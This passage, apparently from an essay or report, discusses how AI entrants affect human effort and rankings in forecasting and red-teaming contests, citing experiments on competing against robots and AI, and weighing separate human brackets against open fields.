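A high rank in an open field can also exaggerate an AI's skill. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. But it was also 37th of the 51 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, so it beat only 14 of them. Its high rank came mostly from finishing ahead of the 500 less active entrants. Answering another question takes a bot very little effort, whereas a person has to find the time.

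Bots do not appear to be driving people away from the Cup. The number of human entrants rose from 539 in autumn 2025 to 1,130 in spring 2026, and the number who answered most of the questions rose from 42 to 54. The increase could have had other causes, and people may have been more willing to enter because bots could not win the prizes.

### Do people try less hard against AI?

Several experiments have measured how people respond to artificial rivals, but none appears to have done so in a red-teaming competition.

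*Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, by Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 60 people raced a robot arm at counting letters and moving blocks. Equal scores gave the person a 50% chance of a small prize, and each extra point added one percentage point to that chance. When the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, people scored 1.7 points less on average, a drop of 8.4%. An extra point was worth the same however fast the robot worked, so the standard models predict no drop. The people seem to have become discouraged, or to have minded losing less when they expected it. An earlier experiment with two human competitors found an effect of almost the same size.

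The description of a rival can matter too. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an all-pay auction for 100 points. Players could see each other's bids and keep raising their own. Some faced another person and others an AI, and the instructions included true descriptions of the opponent that varied in detail.

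When people played against a human but were told nothing about their opponent, the typical winning bid was 56. It was 6.7 points higher when the instructions said the opponent was or might be human, and 8.8 points lower when they mentioned an AI trained to play optimally. Simply mentioning "an AI" had no clear effect. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their bids while already ahead. People who expected an expert machine may have thought that bidding higher was futile.

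Winning bids were also about 9 points lower when the opponent really was an AI, but most of the drop seems to have come from the AI. People's bidding hardly changed, so this is not good evidence of discouragement. Ferraz and Houf also assigned descriptions by session, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results.

Bohren and colleagues tested creative writing, paying a £5 bonus for the top 10% of texts. Telling people that they were also competing against AI slightly reduced the creativity of their work. The effect was statistically significant for women but not for men. By contrast, in *Individuals Expend More Effort to Compete Against Robots Than Humans*, Timmerman, Hsieh and colleagues found that people who had first watched people and robots compete put more effort into competing against robots than against humans.

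The closest field evidence comes from a design platform that introduced an AI system for simple logos. *Threatened by AI* found that some designers who had mainly entered simple logo contests left, while more capable ones moved to complex contests. Successful designers submitted more and better entries per contest, while unsuccessful ones entered more contests without improving their work. Similarly, when programmers at TopCoder faced more human rivals, the best improved and those in the middle did worse. But the designers could also move to harder work, which is possible only while AI is worse at it.

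These effects will become harder to measure because participants in online experiments may use AI to do the work. Belotti and colleagues found that AI can now do most of the standard effort tasks accurately and at negligible cost.

### Separate brackets or an open field

The case for separate brackets is strongest when the organiser wants something from people that AI entrants do not supply. Suppose two people and two AI systems enter a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and a point costs the AI operators a tenth as much as it costs the people. In an open field, the AI systems score 500 between them and the people do nothing. If the organiser reserves 20 of the prize for people, the AI systems score 400 between them and the people score 10 between them.

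Giving up 100 points for those 10 is a bad trade if all points are equally useful, but it may be worth it if people find kinds of failure that AI misses. HackerOne says that bots are good at finding flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual researchers still find most of the flaws that matter most to businesses. A separate bracket also measures what people can do, which an organiser needs to know when training or hiring them. People who keep entering are also still available when the AI systems fail.

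A sponsor who wants the best result, whoever produces it, should open the contest to both people and AI systems. This matters especially in a robustness test, since real attackers can automate their attempts and will not follow a contest's rules. A system that survives a month of attacks typed by hand may fail quickly against a program. An open contest also avoids the problem of enforcing a ban on AI systems. If only honest participants obey the ban, it gives an advantage to the people it was meant to exclude.

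The organiser can let every entrant attack the same systems and reserve some of the prize money for people. This still requires a rule about how much AI help a person may use. A ranking without prize money, as in the Metaculus Cup, gives people less reason to hide such help, but it may also give AI developers less reason to enter.
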